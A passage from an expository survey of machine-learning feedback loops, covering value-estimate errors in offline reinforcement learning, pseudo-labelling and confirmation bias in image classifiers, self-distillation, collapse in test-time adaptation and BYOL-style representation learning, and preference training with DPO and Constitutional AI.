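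A large enough α guarantees, with high probability, that the estimated value of the policy does not exceed its true value. The required α shrinks as the number of records grows. But too large a penalty can make a good policy look worse than a mediocre one that stays close to the data. In *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), CQL trained on mixtures of expert and random records for two simulated robots, and did worse as the random share rose. Part of the decline may be due to having fewer expert records. The penalty gives another reason to expect a decline, because random records reduce d for the expert's actions and so increase the deduction for choosing them.

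### Small errors over long horizons

Value estimates can also go wrong when the data cover every action. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) asked whether far more data would let offline methods solve long tasks. They generated up to a billion steps of data, about a thousand times the usual amount, for each of four simulated robot tasks: moving eight cubes, solving two button puzzles and steering a humanoid through a giant maze.

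None of the four standard methods solved every task, and all four failed completely on the task with eight cubes. Success rates often levelled off far below 100 per cent as the data grew from a million steps to a billion. Using a network 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, improved results on some tasks but did not raise success to 100 per cent. The methods generally did improve with more data when the tasks had fewer cubes or buttons.

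To study value errors in isolation, Park and colleagues used a combination lock, a chain of up to 4,096 states with two actions in each. The right action leads to the next state, the wrong one leads back to the start, and every step gives a reward of -1 until the goal is reached. The data covered all states and actions evenly. DQN with one-step targets and DQN with 64-step targets fit their own targets about equally well, but the one-step version's estimates were much further from the true values. Its errors grew with distance from the goal, and larger networks or slower learning barely reduced them.

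Estimates can fit their targets closely and still be badly wrong. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows that without discounting, the error at a state is exactly the sum of the gaps between estimate and one-step target from that state to the end. If each gap is 0.1 in size over 1,000 steps, the average squared gap is 0.01 in every case below, but the error at the start varies widely.

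| Discount | Typical error if signs are random | Error if all signs agree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 100 |
| γ = 0.99 | 0.7 | 10 |

Xu and colleagues assume that errors have random signs, so the total error grows with the square root of the horizon. Maximisation can make it grow faster, because a policy that picks the highest estimates tends to pick actions with positive errors. Discounting limits the growth in both cases, but at γ = 0.99 a reward 1,000 steps away is weighted by only 0.00004, so long tasks need a discount factor much closer to 1.

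Errors can accumulate in Q-learning without making the estimates diverge. With a value table, the exact update is still a contraction, because changing every estimate by at most D changes the highest by at most D. Errors of limited size at each step therefore shift the values at which the loop settles but do not make the estimates grow without limit. The estimates alone may not be enough to distinguish accumulation from divergence. The ten-action chain settles, but at about 154, which would have counted as soft divergence in the 2018 Atari experiment. The gap between prediction and target is a better indicator, because it can stay small when the loop has settled on wrong values but grows with the estimates when the loop diverges.

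Targets that include several steps of real reward reduce the opportunities for error. Park and colleagues found that such targets improved a standard method on many of the tasks. Their own method, SHARSA, chooses subgoals several steps ahead, learns values only for those choices and uses a second policy for the steps in between. It was the only method with some success on all four tasks, though it did not master them all. Choosing subgoals also helped pure imitation, which learns no values, so biased values explain only part of the failure to scale.

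Longer targets make the estimates depend on the recorded behaviour again. If a good move precedes several blunders in the records, a ten-step target counts the blunders against it. In a test by Xu and colleagues on the combination lock, replacing one recorded action in 500 with the wrong one ruined the estimates from 64-step targets.

*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) keeps one-step targets and uses longer stretches of recorded experience only to set limits on the estimates. Suppose a stretch earned 5 and ended in a state worth 3. Ignoring discounting, its first action must be worth at least 8, so a penalty raises an estimate of 6 but leaves an estimate of 10 alone. A second penalty lowers a later estimate if that estimate plus the reward earned along the way exceeds the best value at an earlier state. The method outperformed both one-step and multi-step targets on a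 range of robot tasks. The limits hold only on average, so in a random environment a lucky stretch can push an estimate too high.

Xu and colleagues' method extends a target through a recorded action only if the network's value estimate for that action is at least as high as its estimates for several alternatives sampled from a model of the data. It averaged 74 per cent success on six long tasks, compared with 62 per cent for Abraham and colleagues' method and 49 per cent for eight-step targets. These were the scores after a million training steps on stored data and a million more with fresh experience. After the first million steps, Xu and colleagues' method averaged only 40 per cent.

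Shorter chains of bootstrapping probably explain little of this improvement. About 77 per cent of the targets still used one step of reward, and none used more than six. The average was roughly 1.3 steps, which would reduce the accumulated error by only about 12 per cent under Xu and colleagues' formula. They attribute the improvement to how targets are selected for extension. The selection relies on the network's own ranking, so if the network overrates one of the sampled alternatives, the target stops there and uses the inflated value.

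## Image classifiers trained on their own labels

Photographs are cheap, but labels can be expensive, especially when only a doctor can supply them. Pseudo-labelling stretches a small number of human labels over a large collection of unlabelled images:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled images.
2. Run it on the unlabelled ones. It gives each image a probability for every class, and the most probable class becomes the pseudo-label.
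3. Drop the pseudo-labels whose probability falls below a threshold, such as 0.95.
4. Train on the human labels and the remaining pseudo-labels together, then return to step 2.

Training a classifier on its own labels goes back to at least 1965. Some versions skip the confidence threshold, and others relabel the images at every update. In all of these image methods, the outside signal comes from human labels, which are often very few. Language models can also make pseudo-labels, by taking a vote among several sampled answers.

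### Why a hard label raises confidence

A hard label puts all the probability on one class. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives the labelled class. This loss reaches zero only at p = 1, so training pushes p up whenever it is below 1.

With two classes, the network computes a score z and converts it to a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A gradient descent step of size 1 on z raises it by 1 − p. An image that starts at 0.70 for "cat" moves to 0.76, then 0.80, and keeps rising. The calculation doesn't use the true class, so a dog image that starts at 0.70 for "cat" rises just as fast.

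If the classifier was well calibrated at the start, about 30 per cent of the images it labels "cat" with 0.70 confidence are not cats. Training on hard labels pushes its confidence on all of these images towards 1, but still only about 70 per cent of them are cats. Confidence is then a poor guide to accuracy, and wrong labels pass the confidence threshold along with right ones.

A soft label keeps all the predicted probabilities. If the target and the prediction are both 0.70, the gradient is zero and the prediction doesn't change. This is the one-number map with s = 0 and b = 1, which preserves errors without making the model more confident in them. Hard labels act more like the recommender that promoted anything above one half, since they push each prediction toward 0 or 1, whichever is closer.

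A real network shares weights between images, so correct labels on similar images can still overturn a wrong pseudo-label. Whether they do depends on how many correct labels there are and how similar the images are.

### Confirmation bias

In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) studied confirmation bias, their name for a network's overfitting to its own wrong labels. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and hid all but 500 or 4,000 of the labels. Their pseudo-labels were soft, giving a probability for each class, but the loss included a term that pushed each prediction towards a single class, so the labels hardened anyway.

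| Error on held-out images | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive pseudo-labelling | 52.4% | 11.4% | 48.5% |
| At least 16 true labels per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% | 46.6% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% | 41.8% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% | 38.8% |

A network trained on the 500 human labels alone had a test error of about 44 per cent, so the naive loop probably did harm, though the comparison is rough because the labels-only network had some extra regularisation. With 4,000 labels alone the error was 19 per cent, and the naive loop reduced it a lot. The same procedure can therefore improve a classifier that is about 81 per cent accurate but harm one that is only about 56 per cent accurate.

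Mixup blends two images and their labels. A picture that is 70 per cent cat and 30 per cent dog gets the target 0.7 "cat" and 0.3 "dog", which discourages the network from making very confident predictions. The other remedy is to set a minimum number of true labels per batch. With 500 labels and batches of 100 images, an average batch contains only about one true label, so the pseudo-labels dominate the loss. Raising the minimum to 16 fixed much of this, but raising it to 64 increased the error from 13.7 to 19.4 per cent, presumably because the network was then trained on the same 500 images too often.

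Arazo and colleagues also tracked the network's certainty in its wrong predictions. This certainty rose sharply under naive training, and mixup reduced it.

The two remedies did not work reliably. With 500 labels and both remedies applied, a different network, Wide ResNet, still had an error of 29.5 per cent. Randomly switching off a tenth of its units during training (dropout) cut the error to 14.1 per cent, but switching off three tenths raised it to 30.6 per cent.

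A worse outcome is that every image gets the same label. To prevent this, the loss rewarded predictions spread evenly over the classes. When Arazo and colleagues made this reward weak and the push towards a single class for each image strong, the error reached 84 per cent, close to the 90 per cent of random guessing. The reward depends on knowing that the classes are equally common, as they are by design in CIFAR-10 but not in most collections of photographs.

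### FixMatch: a threshold and two distortions

Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, combined a strict threshold with a trick that makes the task harder than the labelling. For each unlabelled image, FixMatch does the following:

- It distorts the image weakly, with a random flip and a small shift, and runs the classifier on the result.
- If the top class has a probability of at least 0.95, that class becomes a hard pseudo-label. Otherwise the image contributes nothing to this update.
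- It distorts the same image strongly, for example by changing its colours and blanking out a patch, and trains the classifier to give the pseudo-label for this version.

Each batch also contains human-labelled images, one for every seven unlabelled ones. On CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, FixMatch had an error rate of 5.1 per cent, compared with 49.8 per cent for plain pseudo-labelling and about 40 per cent for training on the labelled images alone with strong distortions.

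The strong distortion matters more than the threshold. When Sohn and colleagues used weak distortions for both labelling and training, accuracy peaked at 45 per cent and then fell to 12 per cent, even with the threshold in place. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.25 raised the error only from 4.8 to 6.4 per cent. By the end of training, 98 per cent of the unlabelled images passed even the 0.95 threshold, and 3.5 per cent of those had wrong labels. The threshold probably has its main effect early on, when few predictions are confident enough to pass and the rest are left out until the classifier improves.

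The first few human labels still strongly affect accuracy. With one labelled image per class, FixMatch reached a median accuracy of 78 per cent when the ten images were typical of their classes, but stayed at 10 per cent, which is chance, when they were outliers.

Later methods vary the threshold by class or adjust it during training, but confirmation bias remains an active research problem. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that a learned procedure for correcting pseudo-labels could make an adaptive-threshold method worse unless it was combined with better image selection.

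A strict threshold can also exclude the images that would most help the classifier improve. *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026) applied a threshold of 0.95 to photographs of clouds. The accepted labels were much more reliable than the rejected ones, but they came mostly from easy, distinctive skies. The classifier's remaining mistakes were on mixed skies and on cloud types that look alike, and few of those images passed the threshold. Pseudo-labelling therefore added little to ordinary training.

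Most current image classifiers start from a network already trained on millions of pictures. *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025) found that such networks still gain from unlabelled images if the method suits them. It recommends combining pseudo-labels from several pretrained networks, which should help where the networks make different mistakes but not where they make the same ones.

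### When correct neighbours outvote a wrong label

It is odd that a classifier can learn from its own labels to be better than it was when it made them. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, proved that this happens under certain conditions. They call two images neighbours if slight distortions of each can produce the same picture. The proof needs three things to be true:

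- The first classifier mislabels less than a third of each class.
- Any group of images from one class, up to the size of the mislabelled share, has a neighbourhood more than three times as large as the group itself. This is the expansion condition.
- Slight distortions rarely change an image's true class. Let μ be the share of images for which they can.

The new classifier minimises a weighted sum of two quantities. One is how often it disagrees with the pseudo-labels, and the other is how often a slight distortion changes its own answer. Its error is then at most

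2/(c − 1) × (old error) + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

where c is the expansion factor, or one divided by the largest mislabelled share in any class if that is smaller. At c = 5 and μ = 0, the error at least halves. At c = 3 the bound promises no improvement.

For example, the first classifier might label ten of a hundred cat photographs "dog". With the theorem's weights at c = 5, each disagreement with a pseudo-label adds a penalty of 1, and each unstable image adds 1.67. Correcting all ten labels therefore adds a penalty of 10. Keeping them avoids that penalty, but the answer has to switch somewhere between a photograph labelled "dog" and a neighbouring one labelled "cat", so at least one of the two is unstable.

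| Correctly labelled neighbours of the ten | Cost of correcting | Cost of keeping | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four each, none shared | 10 | 16.7 | errors corrected |
| One, shared by all ten | 10 | 1.7 | errors remain |
| None | 10 | 0 | errors remain |

In the first row, the classifier could also become stable by labelling the neighbours as dogs too, but that would result in 40 disagreements. In the second, only the shared neighbour needs to be unstable, which is a small penalty for keeping ten wrong labels.

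The last row could describe ten photographs of hairless cats, if no slight distortion makes a hairless cat look like a furry one. The classifier's answers can then match every pseudo-label, stay stable under distortion and still be wrong for all ten. Thousands more unlabelled photographs of hairless cats would not help, though a few human labels might. Pseudo-labelling is good at removing scattered errors but poor at removing those that affect a whole kind of image.

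Expansion must hold across all possible images, because the photographs in a training set are too far apart to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues searched the output of an image generator and found correctly classified neighbours for typical misclassified pictures. This makes the condition plausible but does not measure c for real photographs. The conditions are also not strictly necessary. FixMatch started from labels that gave a network an error rate of about 40 per cent, which is more than the theorem allows, and still reduced the error rate to 5 per cent. The theorem does not account for FixMatch's threshold, which keeps many of the early errors out of training.

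### Self-distillation

Some classifiers improve when they retrain on their own predictions for the same images they first learned from. In self-distillation, one model trains on human labels, and then a new model of the same design trains on the first model's predictions instead of the labels. A third can train on the second model's predictions, and so on, with no new information added after the first model is trained.

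*Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) explained the improvement for a type of regression that penalises complicated curves. The fitted curve is a sum of patterns, from broad to fine. Each fit multiplies a pattern's strength by d/(c + d), where c (unrelated to the c above) is the strength of the penalty, and d is large for broad patterns and small for fine ones.

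If c = 0.1, a broad pattern with d = 1 keeps 91 per cent of its strength in each fit, while a fine one with d = 0.1 keeps half. After three fits, the broad pattern has 75 per cent of its original strength and the fine one 13 per cent. If the fine pattern is mostly noise, the benefit of reducing it outweighs the loss in the broad one. After ten fits the fine pattern has almost disappeared, but the broad one is down to 39 per cent, and after fifty it is below 1 per cent. Each pattern follows the one-number map with s = 0 and b below 1, so the loop is stable and its fixed point is zero everywhere.

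A single fit with a stronger penalty would not have the same effect. In this example, ten fits at c = 0.1 favour the broad pattern over the fine one by a factor of nearly 400, while one fit can favour it by a factor of at most 10, however large c is.

In the paper by Mobahi and colleagues, the penalty also grows from round to round, because each fit is allowed to miss its targets by a fixed amount and the targets keep shrinking. The curve therefore reaches zero after a finite number of rounds. When they fitted eleven noisy points from a sine wave, the curve first improved, then became too flat, and collapsed after four fits. They also retrained image networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for more than ten rounds. Accuracy on the original training labels fell, while accuracy on new images rose at first and then declined, as the theory suggests. The theory applies only approximately to neural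 networks, and only to very wide ones.

*Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* (Pareek, Du and Oh, 2024) showed that in linear regression, several rounds of self-distillation can reduce the avoidable part of the error by a factor as large as the number of input variables, compared with one round. On real data sets, repeated self-distillation cut the squared error by up to 47 per cent.

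The later decline can also be avoided. *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (2026) mixes each round's predictions with the previous targets and proves that, with the best mixing weight, the expected error never rises from one round to the next. Part of this follows directly from the setup, because giving the predictions zero weight leaves the targets unchanged. In practice, the best weight is hard to choose because the true error is unknown.

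### Classifiers that keep adapting after deployment

A classifier in use may receive images affected by fog, snow or a dirty lens, conditions that were absent from its training images. Test-time adaptation updates the network on the incoming images without human labels. Tent, a well-known method, adjusts the network to make its predictions more confident.

*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested how long this kind of adaptation works. The paper ran a standard network with several adaptation methods on streams of 7.5 million photographs, in which one kind of corruption slowly gives way to another, at three levels of difficulty. Its own method, also called RDumb, restores the original weights every 1,000 updates, or 64,000 images.

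| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA: slowly changing teacher, a few weights restored at each step | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA: skips uncertain and repetitive images | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA: ETA with a penalty for leaving the original weights | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb: ETA with resets | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

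The figures are average accuracies. Most methods did worse than a network that never adapted, including some designed to resist collapse. EATA was an exception here, but with a vision transformer, a different type of network, it scored 38.5 per cent on the medium stream, against 42.0 without adaptation and 50.2 with RDumb. Recomputing the network's normalisation averages for each batch, with no training on predictions, gave 42.6, 27.9 and 6.8 per cent, better than every method in the table except EATA and RDumb.

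Resets work because adaptation is faster than decay. ETA reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images and then declined more gradually than it had risen, so starting again loses little accuracy. The exact interval hardly matters either, since accuracy in a separate tuning test stayed between 46.0 and 46.7 per cent for intervals from 500 to 2,000 updates. Resets limit how many rounds the errors have to compound, but they don't remove the feedback itself.

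On the hardest stream, RDumb beat EATA with five of nine networks and lost with the other four. The more lasting lesson may be that short tests can miss failures, because ETA had appeared to work well on an earlier benchmark a tenth as long.

The same problem affects methods in which the pseudo-labels come from a teacher, a slowly changing copy of the network. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) compared such a teacher with one that never changes. On a single pass through a set of corrupted photographs, networks trained with the changing teacher scored 27.3 per cent, and those trained with the frozen one scored 28.8. Averaged over twenty passes, the score was 7.9 per cent with the changing teacher and 31.3 with the frozen one, compared with 18.0 for no adaptation.

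A typical moving teacher is updated by averaging its weights with the student's, giving 99.9 per cent of the weighting to its own and 0.1 per cent to the student's. The original network's share falls to 37 per cent after 1,000 updates and about 0.005 per cent after 10,000, by which time the student's weights, along with its errors, have replaced it. A teacher that moves ten times more slowly only delays this. In one test, the slower teacher beat the frozen one over twenty passes but fell far behind it over a hundred.

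Permanently freezing the teacher sets the feedback strength to zero, because the student's outputs no longer affect its targets. The teacher's mistakes stay in the targets, which are therefore an outside signal with a constant error. Even so, the student clearly outperformed its teacher when trained with a method that compares image features instead of copying labels.

Fixed resets discard what the network has usefully learned, whether or not it is failing. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reset only when predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes, an early sign of collapse. They restore the layers nearest the output first, because damage from wrong labels tends to begin there, and restore more layers when the concentration is worse. Combined with a penalty that protects important weights, this method improved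 on the best earlier result on Press and colleagues' hardest stream by 44 per cent in relative terms. It could still trigger an unnecessary reset if a camera suddenly recorded only sheep, because correct predictions would then be concentrated too.

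## Image representations learned from a copy of the same network

Pseudo-labelling still needs people to name the classes and label a few images. A network can learn from photographs without any labels if its training targets are representations, the lists of numbers it computes to describe each image. *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) introduced one such method, BYOL, in which a slowly changing copy of the network produces the targets.

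BYOL trains an online network with three parts. An encoder turns an image into 2,048 numbers, a projector compresses these to 256, and a predictor uses the 256 to guess the copy's output. The copy has its own encoder and projector but no predictor. Each update has five steps:

1. BYOL makes two distorted views of a photograph, using random crops, flips, blurring and changes of colour.
2. The online network processes one view and the copy processes the other.
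3. BYOL rescales both outputs to length 1. The loss is the squared distance between them, with the copy's output as a frozen target.
4. The two views swap places, BYOL adds the second loss to the first, and a gradient step adjusts the online network.
5. The copy moves slightly towards the online network, keeping 99.6 per cent of its own weights at first and a larger share later.

Grill and colleagues took the idea of the slow copy from the target networks used in reinforcement learning. After training, they kept only the encoder and tested it by training a linear classifier on its outputs, using human labels. The classifier was 74.3 per cent accurate on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Networks of the same design trained with labels from the start reached 76.5 to 78.9 per cent.

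### A constant output satisfies the objective

If the network gives the same output for every image, the predictor can output that constant too, so its prediction matches the target for every pair of views. The loss is then zero, its lowest possible value, but the representation is useless. Researchers call this collapse.

Contrastive methods, the leading approach before BYOL, prevent collapse by also pushing apart the representations of different photographs. BYOL's loss never compares different photographs, so it is puzzling that its representations don't collapse.

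The idea for BYOL came from an experiment with a target that never changes. A network with random weights had an ImageNet accuracy of only 1.4 per cent, but a second network trained to predict the random one's outputs reached 18.8 per cent. If poor targets can produce a better network, that network might supply better targets for the next. Grill and colleagues varied how quickly the copy follows the online network:

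| Share of its own weights the copy keeps per update, at the start | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% (never changes) | 18.8% |
| 99.9% | 69.8% |
| 99% | 72.5% |
| 90% | 68.4% |
| 0% (always identical to the online network) | 0.3% |

Removing BYOL's predictor while keeping the slow copy gave an accuracy of 0.2 per cent, close to the 0.1 per cent of random guessing. But BYOL can work without the slow copy. When Grill and colleagues removed it and raised the predictor's learning rate, accuracy was 66.5 per cent.

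In *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, Chen and He (2020) removed the slow copy. Their method, SimSiam, passes both views through the same encoder and treats one output as a fixed target in each update. It reached 67.7 per cent accuracy after 100 passes through the data. When gradients could also flow into the target, the loss quickly fell to its minimum, the outputs became constant and accuracy was 0.1 per cent.

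Accuracy was also 0.1 per cent without the predictor, because freezing the target then makes no difference. Each view serves once as the prediction and once as the target, so the two frozen losses together change the weights in the same direction as the unfrozen loss, but half as much.

SimSiam is less dependable than these results suggest. In *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning*, Li, Efros and Pathak found that it is extremely sensitive to network size.

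### How a feature escapes from zero

Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, explained much of this behaviour with a linear version of the network. Under simplifying assumptions, the problem splits into separate features that do not affect one another. For each feature, the encoder multiplies its input by a number w and the predictor multiplies the result by p. Suppose the feature has a variance of 1 across images, and the distortions add a variance of σ². If gradients flow into the target, training changes w at the rate

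−w [(1 − p)² + σ²(1 + p²)]

The bracket is positive whenever the distortions have any effect, so w always shrinks towards zero. Making both outputs smaller is an easy way to bring them closer together. With a frozen target, an update can move only the prediction, and the rate becomes

w [p − (1 + σ²)p²]

With σ² = 1 and p = 0.25, the bracket equals 0.125, so w grows. The prediction is too small, and a larger w brings it closer to the target. But the target contains the same w, so it grows too and the gap remains. The value estimates in the two-state example diverged in a similar way. Here the predictor stops the growth, because p also rises and the bracket reaches zero at p = 0.5. Without a predictor, p is fixed at 1 and the bracket is −1, so the feature collapses even with a frozen target.

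Weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero, makes collapse easier in this model. If its strength is η, w grows only when the bracket exceeds η. Tian and colleagues showed that decay also makes the encoder and predictor weights, w and p, end up the same size if their learning rates are equal. At η = 0.08, their shared size has three fixed points: 0, 0.1 and 0.4. A feature that starts below 0.1 shrinks to zero, and one that starts above it settles at 0.4. If η is above 0.125, every feature collapses. Without decay, even a very weak feature can grow if w and p start at the same small positive size.

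Decay also helps because, without it, a feature's final strength depends on the random starting weights, and the predictor may learn something that the encoder does not. On STL-10, a smaller set of photographs, mild decay raised BYOL's accuracy from 70.6 to 74.5 per cent.

The model also explains why a faster predictor can replace the slow copy. A faster predictor reduces the range of starting weights that lead to collapse, although one that learns too fast leaves the encoder almost unchanged. The slow copy instead lags behind while w is growing and so sets a smaller target, which rises as the feature strengthens.

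The theory of linear networks led to a method that also works on real, nonlinear ones. Tian and colleagues calculated a linear predictor from the statistics of the encoder's outputs instead of training it. This gave 72.4 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 69.9 for a trained linear predictor and 72.5 for BYOL's usual two-layer one. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) extends the analysis to networks that predict hidden parts of their input. Features grow if the force that strengthens them exceeds the force that weakens them, and collapse otherwise. Across more than 800 configurations, the size of the predictor's weights and the amount of hidden input shifted this balance, while the slow copy mainly affected how long training took.

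### Was batch normalisation the hidden cause?

Two months after BYOL appeared, the AI company Imbue published a blog post, *Understanding self-supervised and contrastive learning with "Bootstrap Your Own Latent" (BYOL)* (2020), that offered batch normalisation as a simpler explanation. In short training runs on STL-10, accuracy was 57.7 per cent with batch normalisation in the projector and predictor, but 28.3 per cent without it, about the same as for an untrained network. In the failed runs, the outputs for different photographs had a similarity of 0.9999, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

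Batch normalisation rescales outputs using the whole batch, which makes it hard for all the outputs to be the same. Imbue concluded that BYOL was a contrastive method after all, because it implicitly compared each image with the others in its batch. Layer normalisation, which uses one image at a time, gave only 29.4 per cent.

Richemond, Grill and colleagues (2020), in *BYOL works even without batch statistics*, tested on ImageNet whether BYOL needs batch normalisation. Removing all batch normalisation reduced accuracy to 0.1 per cent. They then used one batch to set better starting scales before training, and accuracy without any normalisation was 65.7 per cent. With two other kinds of normalisation, neither of which compares images, accuracy was 73.9 per cent, almost as good as the original BYOL's 74.3 per cent.

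Batch normalisation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent collapse. Chen and He's network collapsed with all its batch normalisation in place once they unfroze the target. Richemond and colleagues think batch normalisation mainly corrects badly scaled starting weights. This fits the linear model, in which a feature that starts too weak can shrink to zero.

### Images and distortions as the outside signal

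BYOL trains without labels or rewards. Its outside signal consists of the photographs and the distortions that people choose to apply to them. In the linear model, σ² is larger for features that the distortions change more, and a feature with a large σ² tends to disappear. At η = 0.08, for example, a feature with σ² = 1 can survive but one with σ² = 3 cannot.

Random changes of colour teach a network to rely less on colour. This helps it recognise a car in any paint, but could make it worse at telling ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. Seitzer, Oquab and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning*, state the underlying assumption that each view contains everything a later task will need. Whether this is true depends on the task, which the people choosing the distortions may not know in advance.

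The choice of distortions also affects how much a network learns. With random crops as the only distortion, BYOL's accuracy fell from 72.5 to 59.4 per cent. The accuracy of SimCLR, a contrastive method, fell further, from 67.9 to 40.3 per cent, because crops of one photograph usually have similar colours and matching colours is enough to tell most photographs apart. Grill and colleagues warn that sound, video and text each need their own distortions, which may take considerable expertise to design.

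### Explicit terms against collapse

Other methods add a loss term that penalises constant outputs. Contrastive methods penalise similar outputs for different images. Others require each output number to vary across images, or penalise output numbers that carry the same information. These terms use statistics from the current batch, so small batches can weaken them. *IConE* (2026) aims to solve this problem.

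*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) replaces the slow copy, the frozen target and the other usual safeguards with a term called SIGReg, which pushes the representations towards a bell-shaped distribution with equal spread in every direction. SIGReg picks random directions, measures each image's position along them, and penalises any departure from a standard bell curve. It therefore penalises a constant output, which would put every image at the same point. LeJEPA reached 79 per cent accuracy on ImageNet with a large network, and its training loss stayed stable in a network with 1.8 billion parameters.

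SIGReg rules out a constant output but is much weaker against partial collapse, in which the outputs vary in only some of the available dimensions. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) constructed batches of 256 representations, each 64 numbers long, that varied in only 48 dimensions, and adjusted them to minimise SIGReg. A statistical test based on SIGReg accepted all of these batches as fully spread out, along with 90 per cent of the batches that varied in only 32 dimensions.

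Measuring along more directions does not help, because the problem is sampling error. By Das and Chaudhari's formula, losing 16 of 64 dimensions makes the variance differ between directions by about 10 per cent, but chance alone produces differences of about 9 per cent in a batch of 256 images. With 1,024 images, chance differences fall to about 4 per cent, and the test detected the missing dimensions.

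Das and Chaudhari's replacement, PolarReg, compares the lengths of the representations and the angles between them with those expected from the bell-shaped distribution. It rejected every collapsed batch that SIGReg had accepted. They also collected ImageNet results for several methods, including these four, which used the same type of network and 400 passes through the data:

| Method | Main safeguard | Accuracy |
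|---|---|---|
| iBOT | slow copy | 79.8% |
| DINO | slow copy | 78.2% |
| PolarReg | explicit term | 76.7% |
| VISReg, a variant of LeJEPA | explicit term | 75.7% |

The methods also differ in other ways, so the table does not isolate the effect of the safeguard. It does show that the simpler methods still performed worse at this size.

### Safeguards in the largest models

The largest models tend to combine safeguards. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a 6.7-billion-parameter network to match targets from a slowly updated copy of itself. A balancing step spreads these targets over many categories so that the images can't all be assigned to one, and an extra loss term spreads out the representations within a batch.

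These safeguards prevented complete collapse, but some of what the network learned still degraded gradually. DINOv3 computes a representation of each small patch as well as one of the whole image, and the patch representations are useful for tasks such as outlining objects. Accuracy at classifying whole images improved throughout training, but performance at outlining objects declined after about 200,000 updates and eventually fell below its early level. The representations of patches had become similar to those of unrelated patches elsewhere in the image.

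Siméoni and colleagues repaired this damage with a second, older copy. Their method, Gram anchoring, makes the similarities between patches match those in the older copy but lets the representations themselves change. Even when applied after a million updates, it produced large improvements within 10,000 more. Copies from 100,000 and 200,000 updates worked about equally well, but one from a million was worse, presumably because it already had the damage. The repair may not transfer directly to other models, since *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) found that its effects depended on the size of the network and the choice of older copy.

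Seitzer and colleagues tried to prevent both kinds of failure from the start. Their method, JEM, assigns each patch to one of 4,096 categories. One loss term rewards confident assignments that differ between images, so it doesn't reward a constant output. With that term alone, every patch in an image could still carry the same information, so a second term makes the final representation preserve how similar the patches are to one another in the copy's layers.

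JEM trained stably at up to 7 billion parameters. At that size it beat DINOv3 at dividing images into labelled objects and background regions, using a twelfth as much training data and no later repair stage. It still uses a slowly updated copy of the network, because Seitzer and colleagues got their best results with one.

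## Language models that judge their own answers

A request for advice can have many good answers. People usually find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write the best one, so developers train language models on these preferences. In the standard method, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second model, called the preference model, learns to give a higher score to the answer people preferred. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to write answers that score highly.

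Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the preference model. It compares the language model with a copy from before training. If training has multiplied the preferred answer's probability by A and the rejected answer's by B, the loss for that pair is

loss = −log σ(m), where m = β (log A − log B) and σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

At β = 0.1, the loss starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.63 once the preferred answer is twice as likely as before and the rejected one half as likely. It keeps falling as the gap widens. As with hard pseudo-labels for images, a mistaken preference influences training as strongly as a correct one.

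Paying people to compare answers is expensive, so developers often have a language model do it. How errors spread depends largely on whether this judge stays fixed or changes along with the model it helps train.

### A frozen judge

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced human judgements of harm with a model's judgements. The "constitution" is a list of 16 short principles that people wrote, and training has five steps:

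1. A model already trained to be helpful answers a harmful request, criticises its own answer under one of the principles and rewrites it. It does this four times in a row.
2. A second model learns from the rewritten answers, then writes two answers to each of 182,831 harmful prompts.
3. A feedback model reads each pair along with a principle and gives the probability that each answer is the less harmful one.
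4. A preference model learns from these probabilities and from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.
5. Reinforcement learning trains the model from step 2 to score highly with the preference model, which no longer changes.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human labels of harm. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Bai and colleagues told these crowdworkers to mark down evasive answers. The people who supplied the older labels had no such instruction and often rewarded evasion.

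Probabilities worked much better as labels than simply marking one answer as the winner. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Training improved when Bai and colleagues limited them to between 0.4 and 0.6.

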